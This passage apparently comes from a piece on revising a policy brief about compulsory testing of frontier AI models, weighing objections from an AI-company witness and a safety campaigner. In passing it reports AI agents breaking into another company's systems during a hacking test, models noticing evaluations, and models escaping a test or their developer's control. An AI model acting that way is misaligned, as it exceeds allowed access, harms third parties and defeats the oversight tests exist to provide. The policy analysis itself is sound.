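The one choice the researchers made themselves was to stop at three options. They left out the bill to ban superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, and a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Both bills belong on the separate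 sheet of references, with a sentence on each, so a member who favours either can see the researchers knew about it.

### What a company witness would attack

A sceptical witness from an AI company would probably start with the first finding. The brief puts the July break-in at the top of a page about outside testers, so a hurried reader will assume that outside testers would have prevented it. The witness would then point out that the break-in happened by accident during a test, and that the committee's bill would require more tests.

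The researchers should accept that objection. They had noticed the problem themselves while weighing the evidence and then lost it when they cut the text to two pages, which is a common way for a sound analysis to become a misleading summary. They replace the line with this:

> In July, AI agents broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's test of their hacking skills. One incident can't show how often this happens, and further testing could cause more incidents unless the law also sets security rules for tests.

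The witness might also say that good tests don't exist yet, which even supporters of private verifiers concede. This is a serious argument against option C, because a regulator would be approving or refusing models based on scores it couldn't trust. It is much weaker against option B, because testers could read incident logs and training records while better tests were being developed. The witness could add that the White House deadline has already solved the problem. The researchers can answer that they'll report in February on whether it has.

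### What a safety campaigner would attack

On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for compulsory independent audits and binding government standards, which they called the minimum for a federal law. A campaigner who agreed with them would dislike that the brief lists voluntary testing first, as if it were the norm. She might also ask why the brief credits OpenAI with holding back one model but leaves out the May incident that OpenAI kept quiet about. It would be fair to call this selective, and the researchers could add the incident to their February update if OpenAI confirms the dates.

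She would have less reason to complain about the phrase "we don't know whether compulsory testing would prevent a disaster". The letter says experience has shown "time and again" that technology companies can't set their own safety rules. A few incidents support concern about company rules, but they don't show that a particular testing law would work. The campaigner can correctly reply that there is no proof voluntary testing prevents disasters either.

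Her best point concerns the second trigger, which goes off only after a company has ignored a warning and released the model. That is too late if the company has published the weights. The trigger also relies on testers having something to warn about, and the brief's own third finding says that a model may notice their tests. So the researchers rewrite it:

> "Under B, a vote on C should follow within 60 days if a developer releases a model against its testers' written advice, or if a model again gets out of a test or out of its developer's control, even if nobody is hurt."

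Without the word "again", the July break-in would already have met the condition, and the researchers would in effect be recommending an immediate vote on approval while claiming to recommend nothing. By including the word, they treat July as a first warning, which is also a judgment. A member who thinks one break-in was enough can strike out the word, so the researchers add it to the list headed "Your choices".
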